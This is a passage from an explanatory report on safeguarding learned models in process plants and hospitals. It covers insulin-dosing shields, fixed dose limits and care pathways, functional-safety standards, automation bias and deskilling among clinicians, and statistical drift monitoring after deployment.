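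Kwon and colleagues trained each controller on a single patient from one age group and type of diabetes, in one-day scenarios. They then tested it on new patients for seven simulated days without retraining. Their main measure was time in range, the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The table shows time in range without any protection, followed by the percentage points that their run-time shield added for new patients.

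| Algorithm | Training patient | New patients | Gain, type 1 | Gain, type 2 with pump | Gain, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
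| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met the training targets of more than 80% time in range and a clinical risk index below 5. The eighth, PCPO, failed even on its training patient. On new patients, the seven that had met the targets all missed both, and their time in range fell by an average of about 10 percentage points, or roughly two and a half hours a day. The drop would probably be smaller if the algorithms were trained on many patients instead of one, but the results show that a controller can satisfy a safety constraint throughout training and still violate it on a new patient.

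The shield checks each recommendation before the patient receives it. It pairs each of the controller's most likely insulin doses with every possible meal size and forecasts glucose over the next two hours for each pair. It makes a pair less likely to be chosen if the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high. If glucose is already below 60 mg/dL, a fixed rule blocks all insulin and requires carbohydrates, regardless of the forecast.

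The forecasts come from a second learned model, which combines several models of how glucose might evolve, weighting them to best fit the patient's recent readings. The shield can therefore adjust to someone who absorbs insulin unusually fast without any change to the controller.

Kwon and colleagues prove a guarantee for this design. If the forecast overestimates glucose by no more than 10 mg/dL with probability at least 1 − α, any option whose forecast stays above 80 mg/dL will keep true glucose above the clinical limit of 70 with at least the same probability. The proof is just subtraction, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the forecasts are for a new patient. The shield in the experiments was also weaker than the one in the proof, because it made risky options less likely without forbidding them, and because the researchers switched off the forecasting check between 60 and 80 mg/dL,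 where noise had caused it to trigger repeated doses of carbohydrate.

The shield helped in most cases, but the gains of 13 to 14 points in the paper's abstract apply only to two algorithms in type 2 patients with a pump. The average gain over all 24 combinations is about 5.6 points. Without PCPO, it is about 6 points, so the shield recovered somewhat more than half of the loss. This comparison is rough because the unprotected results differ by up to 3 points between the paper's tables. For type 2 patients without a pump, the shield increased time in range with three algorithms but also made glucose more variable.

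A simpler shield with fixed rules, modelled on pumps that suspend insulin when glucose is low, often did worse than no shield. It corrected high glucose aggressively, which caused low glucose, and then recommended food, which raised glucose again. But fixed rules sometimes did better than the forecasting shield when the controller was very poor, because the forecasting shield could only choose among the controller's suggestions.

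These results come from a setting that favours the shield, because the forecasting model was tested on the same simulator that produced its training data. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts. A real patient may differ from the simulator in ways that affect both the controller and the shield.

### Dose limits, hard stops and care pathways

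Hospitals already limit some actions. Many infusion pumps store a soft and a hard dose limit for each drug in their library. A nurse can override the soft limit after confirming the dose, but cannot override the hard limit. Prescribing software can impose a hard stop, which blocks an order until a clinician changes it or obtains approval. Either safeguard would catch a gross error in a dose suggested by a learned model, provided that the safeguard's limits were based on the patient's weight and the drug's accepted range and not on the model.

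These safeguards share the weaknesses of fixed limits in a plant. A dose within the limit can still be wrong for a patient with failing kidneys. A hard stop can delay treatment for a patient who needs an unusual dose, so the hospital needs a quick way to override it, such as a call to a pharmacist. A maximum dose does not protect a patient who receives too little. Automated insulin pumps partly address this by returning to a preset background dose when they lose the glucose signal.

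The best fallback for a sepsis alert is a care pathway that runs whether or not the alert fires. Nurses take vital signs at fixed intervals and score them using a published rule, and a doctor comes to the bedside if the total is high. Under the UK's National Early Warning Score, for example, a patient with a total of 5 or more should get an urgent review.

As in a plant, the pathway's value depends on its independence from the model. If the model and the pathway each miss 40% of cases independently, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If they miss the same patients, they still miss 40%. The true figure will usually be in between, since both rely on vital signs and a patient with normal vital signs is hard for either to detect. If a ward takes observations less often because it trusts the model, the pathway becomes less able to protect patients from the model's mistakes.

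### Why a missed alert has no trip limit

A plant's safety system works because engineers can specify a quantity to measure, a limit it must not cross, and an action that makes the plant safe. For example, a relief valve can open when the pressure in a reactor gets too high.

A filter cannot correct a missed sepsis alert, because the model has issued no command. The miss is also hard to detect, because no alert is the correct output for most patients and no single measurement separates sepsis from other illnesses. A hospital could set an automatic alarm for very low blood pressure or very high lactate, and this backstop is worth having. But these values often mean that organs are already failing, so the alarm would catch many cases too late to replace the model's early warning. An alarm set to trigger at less extreme values would go off for many patients with other conditions.

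There is also no safe state to return to. A plant can shut down, at a cost, but a hospital can't give antibiotics to every patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, because the drugs have side effects and encourage resistant bacteria, and treating the wrong illness may delay the right treatment. The plant methods above are therefore much better suited to models that recommend doses than to models that raise alarms.

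### Standards and official guidance

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how much they can affect a safety function. The last column gives examples for a chemical plant.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to make automatic decisions | A network that decides when to shut down a reactor |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model that diagnoses faults in a shut-off valve |
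| B1, B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | A tool that helps to choose trip limits |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A learned controller that changes how often the reactor trips |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model that forecasts product prices |

The report also divides the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology entirely under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra verification. No known methods reduce the risk of Class III enough, so the report gives no way to use it at levels A to C. Deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III. For levels A to C, the report assumes that all learning happens before use, which rules out a model that keeps updating itself while in use at the plant.

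Level C is easy to overlook. A learned controller needs more than separate hardware to be in level D, because it may still affect the safety system's performance by running the plant closer to its limits. If the safety system fails one time in a hundred and the controller raises demands on it from one every ten years to one every two, unprotected events rise fivefold, from 0.001 to 0.005 a year.

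TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It observes that mature safety standards don't cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it in safety functions.

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and eight other cyber agencies is also voluntary. Besides warning about language models in safety decisions, it advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and to provide a way back to conventional automation or manual control for every process that uses AI. Operators should set thresholds for that switch in advance and add the AI system's failure states to their safety and incident procedures, with instructions for bypassing or replacing it. The agencies don't specify thresholds or how quickly the fallback should take over, so each plant has to work these out from its own process.

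ISO and IEC are developing a more detailed document, TS 22440, in three parts. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* entered the work programme in May 2024 and will contain the requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will cover conventional safety functions that guard an AI system as well as AI inside safety functions. Part 2 will give guidance. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will give examples, was still a committee draft when voting and comments closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can change considerably before publication, so a plant that wants to put a learned model in a safety function today must build its case from IEC 61508, IEC 61511 and the advice in TR 5469.

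## Relying on clinicians and operators to catch errors

Automatic safeguards can't correct a missed sepsis alert, so the patient depends on a nurse or doctor noticing the illness without an alert. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) report that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that hospitals can't treat this review as a failsafe, because that would mean assuming that busy clinicians can, while caring for patients, reliably detect errors in software whose workings they can't see.

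The earlier estimate of harm included u, the probability that nobody notices an error until it has done harm. Putting a model in advisory mode lowers u only if the person reviewing its output can notice the error.

### What a person needs to catch an error

To stop a wrong output, a person needs information that doesn't come from the model, time to look at it, the skill to interpret it, a reason to doubt the model, and the authority to overrule it. If each of these were present in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five would be present in only 59% of cases (0.9⁵).

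Plant operators often have nothing to compare a soft sensor's estimate with until the next laboratory sample. A doctor can examine the patient, but some outputs are much easier to check than others. A radiologist can check a suspected fracture on the X-ray in seconds, but nobody can confirm today that a patient has a 20% risk of deteriorating tomorrow. People defer to a model more often when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

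The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises an argument by the scholar Price that rushed care, which is most common in poorly funded settings, leaves little time for careful oversight.

When a model fails silently, clinicians and operators have no reason to doubt it, and a long run of correct outputs gives them good reason to trust it. Even those who doubt it may face extra work or legal risk if they act on their doubts. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the output may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Rejecting it means extra documentation, a conversation to reassure the patient, and possible liability if the tool turns out to be right.

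Formal authority doesn't always remove this pressure. The ENEOS operators, for example, were free to stop the model but still telephoned to ask whether they could. HIFA's *The Lancet: Who's really in the loop?* reproduces extracts from a 2026 article that proposes shifting more of the liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy these tools.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of the size of this bias. In that study, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product.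 The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong, although they had the mammogram in front of them. The size of the effect may differ in practice. The researchers made up the suggestions, and a product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably lose its users' trust. But users have less reason to check a product that is wrong 1% of the time, so the bias could also be stronger.

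*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a randomised simulation, tested 20 radiology residents at two levels of training on written breast-imaging cases. The odds of automation bias were about eleven times lower in the more advanced group (odds ratio 0.09). In Dratsch's study, the odds of a wrong grade after a wrong suggestion were only about three times lower for the most experienced readers than for the least experienced. The newer estimate is weaker evidence because the simulation was small and used no real images.

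Wrong advice can make people perform worse than they would with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct advice raised the chance of an accurate decision tenfold (probably an odds ratio), while incorrect advice lowered accuracy well below the baseline. The same review reports that explaining a model's output does not consistently help and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

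*Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants.

Hospitals sometimes count overridden alerts to check that staff are thinking for themselves. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reviewed 50 studies and found four that reported this count, with override rates from 12% to 38%. An override rate is hard to interpret unless the hospital also knows how many alerts were wrong. If 13% of alerts are correct, as at Michigan, a clinician with perfect judgement would override 87% of them. An override rate of 38% would then mean that staff were acting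 on many false alerts, whereas it would mean that they were rejecting many true alerts if 90% were correct.

### Failing to act when no alert comes

The errors above are errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. A silent miss leads to an error of omission, in which a person does nothing because the model gave no alert. A doctor can check a wrong alert by examining the patient, but after a miss nothing prompts the doctor to do so.

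In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges and respond to events in a simulated flight task. Some students had an automated aid that announced most but not all of the events. They responded to 59% of the unannounced events, while students without the aid responded to 97% of the same events. The gauges were correct throughout, so the students with the aid had all the information they needed.

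These figures can go into the earlier formula for the sensitivity at which a model stops being worthwhile:

(0.97 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) ≈ 0.93.

If people always respond to announced events, an aid has to announce about 93% of events before people do better with it than without it. In the earlier hospital example, where staff recognised 70% of cases without a model and 60% of unflagged cases with one, the break-even point was only 25%. Neither figure is a good guide to a real ward, because sepsis is harder to recognise than a gauge out of range, and nurses take observations whether or not an alert has fired. But the gap between the figures shows how much the break-even point depends on whether staff stay vigilant, which few hospitals measure.

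Telling staff to be more suspicious would not help much, because most unflagged patients do not have sepsis. At Michigan, about one in 50 unflagged encounters involved it, so a doctor looking for missed cases would have to re-examine about 50 unflagged patients to find each one.

### Alert fatigue and alarm floods

Staff who receive many false alerts develop alert fatigue and start to ignore alerts, including correct ones. If a model flags a share s of true cases and staff respond to a share r of its alerts, the model's sensitivity in practice is about s·r.

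Lowering a model's alert threshold can reduce the share of cases that get a response, because staff may respond to a smaller proportion of alerts when there are more of them. Suppose a model flags 60% of sepsis cases and staff respond to 80% of its alerts, so 48% of cases get a response. The hospital then lowers the threshold so that the model flags 75% of cases, but the number of alerts triples and staff respond to only half of them. The share of cases that get a response falls to about 38%, even though the model's measured sensitivity has increased.

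Plant operators have a different problem, because their alarms may be rare and correct for weeks and then arrive all at once when a single fault upsets many measurements. Engineers commonly call more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator an alarm flood. HSE's investigation of the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 found that two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. Liquid kept filling a vessel because its outlet valve had closed while the control system showed the valve as open. The operators needed to find that false reading among hundreds of mostly correct alarms.

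A hospital can reduce alert fatigue by making alerts more accurate or sending fewer of them. In a plant, more accurate alarms would not prevent a flood of them, because each alarm may already be correct. Plants instead try to suppress alarms that follow from a known cause and show the most urgent ones first. A learned model that predicts upsets may help by warning operators before a flood starts, but warnings that arrive during one add to their load.

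### Taking over from automation

An operator who takes over from a learned controller often does so when the plant is already behaving abnormally. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is difficult. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to people, so operators get less practice at running the plant but still have to handle its hardest situations. Bainbridge also noted that people are poor at watching for rare events for long periods.

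Feedback control can hide a developing fault. Bainbridge pointed out that the effects may not become apparent until the controller can no longer compensate for them. Suppose a heat exchanger is fouling and the controller keeps the reactor at 170 °C by opening the cooling valve a little further each day. The temperature stays flat for weeks. When the valve is fully open, the temperature starts to rise, and the operator takes over a reactor with no spare cooling. An operator running the valve by hand would have noticed that it needed to be opened further every day.

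A display of the valve's position over several weeks would give the operator the same clue. Regular periods of manual operation would also preserve some skill, though the process would run less efficiently during them. Automatic fallback is still needed when the process moves faster than a person can respond.

### Loss of skill

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported evidence that experienced doctors may lose skill after a few months of using AI. They studied four colonoscopy centres in Poland that introduced software to highlight possible polyps on the video. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. A higher rate is associated with fewer later cancers and deaths.

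In colonoscopies done without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Lost skill may not explain the whole drop. The study had no comparison group of centres that never used AI, so a change in patients or workload could have contributed. The detection rate in colonoscopies done with AI was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%. If doctors had only become dependent on the software, their results with it should not have fallen. The centres also did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so doctors may have had less time for each patient.

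*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial designed to study how doctors change after using AI, notes that evidence on this question is still scarce. It adds that randomised trials found higher detection rates with AI, but more recent studies of everyday use have cast doubt on the benefit.

If the loss of skill is real, it weakens the case for treating staff as a fallback. In the earlier example, staff who had never used the sepsis model recognised 70% of cases. If a year of relying on it reduced that to 65%, switching the model off would leave them at 65% until they relearned the skill. The break-even sensitivity would drop from 25% to

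(0.65 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 12.5%.

A model that had deteriorated to a sensitivity of 20% would then seem worth keeping, because the alternative had become worse too.

### MASAI: when people and a model do better together

The best evidence that people and a model can do better together comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden. The trial assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

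The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* describes a trial that compared AI-supported screening with standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

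| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one is due, so they are the closest measure of what screening missed. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its goal of showing that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* calls the result a 12% reduction, but a difference this size could easily be due to chance. The same article reports earlier results from the trial, in which AI reduced reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%.

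The higher sensitivity came mostly from those extra detections. Sensitivity is the share of all screening-detected and interval cancers that screening found. Based on the published rates, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If the interval cancer rate had been 1.76 per 1,000 in both groups, sensitivity with AI would still have been about 78%. Extra detections help patients if they catch dangerous cancers early, but some could be cancers that would never have caused harm.

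In this workflow, a radiologist examines every image even when the software highlights nothing, whereas a low sepsis score on a ward usually means that nobody makes an extra assessment. The image also gives the radiologist evidence independent of the software, and reading it is a scheduled task, while a sepsis alert interrupts other work. The software is mainly used to decide which images justify a second reader.

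The trial did not test what would happen if the model deteriorated. If a new scanner made the software give cancers low scores, those images would go to one radiologist instead of two, so the system would remove the second reading from the cases that most needed it. AJMC (2026) lists other limits: the trial took place in one country, covered one screening round, and might have had different results with less experienced radiologists.

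Giving doctors access to a good model does not by itself ensure better diagnoses. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model performed well alone. A later trial found a modest improvement. Other work suggests that the benefit is larger when doctors receive training or the workflow requires them to work through the case with the model.

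### Advisory models in two plants

Evonik's gray-box models at Marl and Antwerp recommend settings for processes that handle four-carbon (C4) hydrocarbons. One process separates 1-butene from a mixed feed by distillation, and another joins small butene molecules into larger ones. Chemical Processing reports that the models produce recommendations within seconds and that operators review them before changing anything.

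This setting suits operator review because the aim is to save energy while keeping the product within specification. A poor recommendation would usually waste steam or spoil some product, and measurements of the product could reveal the error. The article reports a 6% saving in steam but not how many recommendations operators rejected, so it doesn't show how often they caught a bad one. If operators accept every recommendation, their review delays control actions without protecting against errors.

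Evonik is also developing a way to transfer the models' results to its control systems automatically. If the company no longer requires operators to approve the results, it will need other safeguards. A record of which recommendations operators rejected, and why, would help engineers choose those safeguards.

Honeywell is testing its Experion Operations Assistant, a model that gives operators warnings instead of settings, at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. The pilot is on a delayed coking unit, which heats heavy oil residue until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. BIC Magazine reports that, in preliminary results, the system forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before an alarm.

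Twelve minutes could be enough to prevent an alarm flood, but an average of five warnings can hide short ones. Four warnings of five minutes and one of 40 would average 12. The report also doesn't give the number of false forecasts or of events the system missed. Operators would soon ignore a system that made 200 false forecasts and only five correct ones.

Port Arthur keeps its conventional alarms, so a missed forecast should leave operators no worse off than before, provided they watch the unit as closely as they used to. The pilot would be more informative if it also measured how quickly operators respond to upsets the system fails to predict.

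### Oversight after launch

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for ongoing clinician oversight after launch. The review proposed a six-point checklist covering the whole life of a model. Yesil does not name the review or explain how the studies were chosen.

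Yesil concludes that oversight vanishes once the software goes live, but this count can't support so strong a claim. The review counted only what published studies reported, and a hospital may have a procedure that its researchers did not describe. The sample is also small. Even if the 12 were a random sample and reported everything, the true share of deployments with a formal mechanism could be as high as 22%. The count also doesn't measure how often clinicians caught errors, with or without a formal mechanism.

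*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals in England, examined disagreements between clinicians and fracture-detection software during its deployment and used the findings to write a checklist for later projects. Studying disagreements can reveal errors that either the clinicians or the software catch, but not those that both miss. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, lists measuring alert fatigue, over-reliance and loss of skill among the problems that researchers still need to solve.

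For the short term, Price proposes giving clinicians clear and limited oversight duties, with training and continuing support, so that oversight doesn't compromise their other work. For a sepsis model, a nurse might be responsible for assessing flagged patients and taking scheduled observations on everyone else. Someone with access to all the records, and paid time to study them, would check whether the model had started to miss cases.

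## Finding silent failures after the model is in use

A nurse who sees only her own patients can't tell that a sepsis model has started to miss more cases across the hospital. Someone has to examine the model's data as a whole, but few products come with a plan for this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had such a plan. In November 2026 the head of ECRI, a non-profit that collects reports of problems with medical devices, said the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real-world use. He gave no timetable (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026).

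The fastest checks are the least conclusive, so a site needs several.

| Check | Usual delay | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | Minutes to hours | A dead sensor or an empty field | Values that are wrong but plausible |
| Distribution of inputs | Days to months | New kinds of patients, feedstocks or instruments | A changed relation between inputs and outcomes |
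| Scores and alert rates | Days to months | A threshold that no longer suits the site | Alerts at the usual rate for the wrong patients |
| A second measurement | Hours in a plant, often weeks in a hospital | Errors in individual estimates | Errors that both measurements share |
| Confirmed outcomes | Weeks to months | A loss of accuracy | Cases nobody diagnosed and events that treatment prevented |

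### Data feeds

Software can count the values that arrive each hour for each input, compare that count with the usual one, and check units, ranges and time stamps. If a ward starts to record oxygen in a different field, the share of its patients with an entry in the expected field will fall to zero the same day. In a plant, software can also check for readings that stop changing, as the tank level reading did at Buncefield.

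Staff may notice a problem before the software detects it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight, recommends watching for signals such as clusters of overridden outputs, IT tickets, near misses and unusual processing times. It suggests a weekly or monthly review, with an extra one after an incident, a sudden change in performance or a system update.

### Comparing recent inputs with earlier ones

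A two-sample test asks whether two sets of cases could plausibly come from the same distribution. Let x₁ to xₙ be reference cases from the period when the site tested the model, and x′₁ to x′ₘ recent ones. The test computes

D = ‖ (1/n)·Σ φ(xᵢ) − (1/m)·Σ φ(x′ⱼ) ‖²,

where φ turns each case into a list of numbers, and D adds up the squared differences between the two average lists. If φ(x) is simply x, D compares averages, and it overlooks a thermometer whose readings vary twice as much around the same average. Adding x² to the list makes D sensitive to that as well. The test called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a list rich enough to reveal any difference between the distributions, given enough data.

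D is rarely zero even when nothing has changed, so analysts need to know how large it can get by chance. They pool the two sets, shuffle them into two new groups of the original sizes, and recompute D. If b of B shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B).

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, used 200 reference X-rays, 200 recent ones and 999 shuffles. If four shuffles matched or exceeded the observed value, p would be (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. When the images had not changed, their tests raised an alarm in one or two of every 30 trials, close to the 5% false-alarm rate the tests were set to allow.

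A shuffling test assumes that the cases are independent. Temperatures recorded a minute apart on a distillation column are nearly identical, so 200 consecutive readings contain much less information than the records of 200 patients, and the test would raise far too many false alarms. Engineers can use widely spaced readings or shuffle whole blocks of consecutive readings.

The number of cases strongly affects which changes a test can detect. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario. The model's AUROC barely changed when COVID-19 arrived. A test that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the shift in the data, but with a delay. The team then altered the mix of patients artificially. With 4,000 images in each sample, the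 test detected an increase in male patients only when it reached 40%, and with 500 images it never detected the increase. A small hospital could take months to collect 4,000 new images. The test was also much more sensitive to some groups than others, for reasons the team could not explain. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in those aged 65 or over only when it reached 30%.

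In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) applied MMD to the predictions of a model that estimated the risk of death in hospital within two weeks. They used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. MMD detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. It did not flag a switch at two hospitals to a more sensitive troponin test, which doctors use to detect heart damage. The new troponin test may not have affected the predictions, or MMD may have missed a difference that mattered.

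The length of the comparison period also affected whether a shift was detected. The Toronto team found no shift when they compared the pandemic as a whole with earlier data, but they found one in April 2020, during the first wave, when they used a 14-day window. A long window can average out a brief change, while a short one has less power to detect a small change because it contains fewer cases.

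The SafeML method runs such comparisons while a model is working, so a system can react at once. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) used it to check a network that reads traffic signs for a simulated convoy of vehicles. SafeML measures the Wasserstein distance between new images and the training images, and estimates from random resamples how often a distance that large would occur by chance. A probabilistic model then combines the result with other evidence, such as the distance between vehicles, and can switch the convoy to a more cautious mode.

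A plant could use the same design to decide when to hand control to a PID loop, but it would have to choose between two rules because the paper is unclear about which applies. The equation flags an image if any of its three colour channels has a p-value of 0.01 or less, while the explanation also describes a rule requiring all three to deviate. If the channels were independent, the first rule would flag about 3% of normal images and the second about one in a million.

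### Alarms for changes that do no harm

A statistically significant change in the inputs may have no effect on the model. Badea and colleagues demonstrated this with two networks that summarise each X-ray as a list h of 1,024 numbers and compute their outputs from it as

z = W·h + b,

where W and b are fixed after training. If a change δ satisfies W·δ = 0, then W·(h + δ) + b = W·h + b, so adding δ to every image's list alters the list but not the outputs. The team made six such changes. An MMD test on the internal lists raised an alarm for all six, and the same test on the outputs for none.

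Badea's team also altered the images, for example by blurring or darkening them. The test on the internal lists raised an alarm in 97% of these trials, compared with 52% for the test on the outputs. But when the team directly shifted the outputs of two other networks, the test on the internal lists missed all six shifts, while the test on the outputs caught the four larger ones.

The best warning sign also depended on the kind of harm. The average change in predicted probabilities gave the best estimate of how much accuracy the probabilities had lost, but it estimated the fall in AUROC less well than guessing the average fall. These results come from artificial changes to images, and the two main networks had AUROCs of only 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum the team had set in advance. They are still good evidence that a site should test inputs and outputs separately. An alarm on the inputs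 alone is a reason to check the data source, while a change in the outputs makes it more urgent to check accuracy.

### A stable AUROC and a rising alert rate

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) followed models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals. The research team, which included staff from the software supplier Dedalus HealthCare, trained the models on older records and tested them on later ones. They found no significant difference in AUROC between any two years. The table shows the sepsis results at hospital M, a community hospital. The last column is the alert rate divided by the incidence.

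| Year | Stays with sepsis | AUROC | Stays with an alert | Alerts per sepsis case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.67% | 0.963 | 11.86% | 7.1 |
| 2019 | 1.49% | 0.964 | 13.12% | 8.8 |
| 2020 | 1.24% | 0.955 | 14.65% | 11.8 |
| 2021 | 1.66% | 0.956 | 17.17% | 10.3 |

Between 2018 and 2021, staff would have received about 530 more alerts per 10,000 stays for the same number of sepsis cases. AUROC would not show this because it depends only on how patients are ranked. If all the scores rise together, the ranking stays the same but more patients cross the alert threshold. The researchers thought the scores probably rose because patients' records contained more observations each year. The increase began before the pandemic, and nothing similar happened at the other hospital, which specialises in heart disease and diabetes.

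The researchers concluded that the models were still clinically useful, because their net benefit had not changed significantly. Net benefit subtracts false alerts from true ones, weighting each false alert by t/(1 − t), where t is the alert threshold. At hospital M's sepsis threshold, a risk of about 2.7%, one true alert offsets about 36 false ones. The 530 extra alerts therefore offset only about 15 true ones. If staff respond to fewer alerts as the number rises, the real loss could be much larger.

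AUROC could have hidden other problems too. The researchers scored each patient at the end of the stay because the records did not show when the illness began, so a model could have alerted later each year and kept the same AUROC. The annual samples were also fairly small. If hospital M's stays were spread evenly over the years, each year had roughly 240 sepsis cases, and only an AUROC change of about 0.025 or more would have been statistically significant.

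*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) warns that an overall figure can also hide a failure in one group of patients. In Toronto, the AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease when BNP testing changed, and by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system.

A hospital can count alerts without knowing the diagnoses, so this is usually faster than measuring accuracy, but a gradual rise still takes time to confirm. The rise in hospital M's alert rate from 11.86% to 13.12% equals three standard errors after about 5,900 stays, which takes nearly five months at 1,200 stays a month. A sudden doubling would be obvious within days. *Longitudinal Model Shifts* cites a hospital where sepsis alerts more than doubled during the pandemic and staff had to switch the model off.

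### Estimating failure without confirmed outcomes

Researchers have tried to detect a loss of accuracy before anyone knows the true outcomes. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, look for cases on which equally plausible versions of a model disagree. Their method, D3M, trains a network with a range of plausible weights for its last layer instead of a single set. It draws K alternative versions from that range and computes

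R = the largest value, over k = 1 to K, of (1/m)·Σ 1[ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ],

where ȳᵢ is the main model's answer for case i, ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the answer of version k, and the bracket counts 1 when they differ. R is therefore the highest share of the m cases on which any version disagrees with the main model. The method computes R many times on familiar cases to learn its usual range. In the main tests, it raised an alarm when R for new cases exceeded the 90th percentile of that range.

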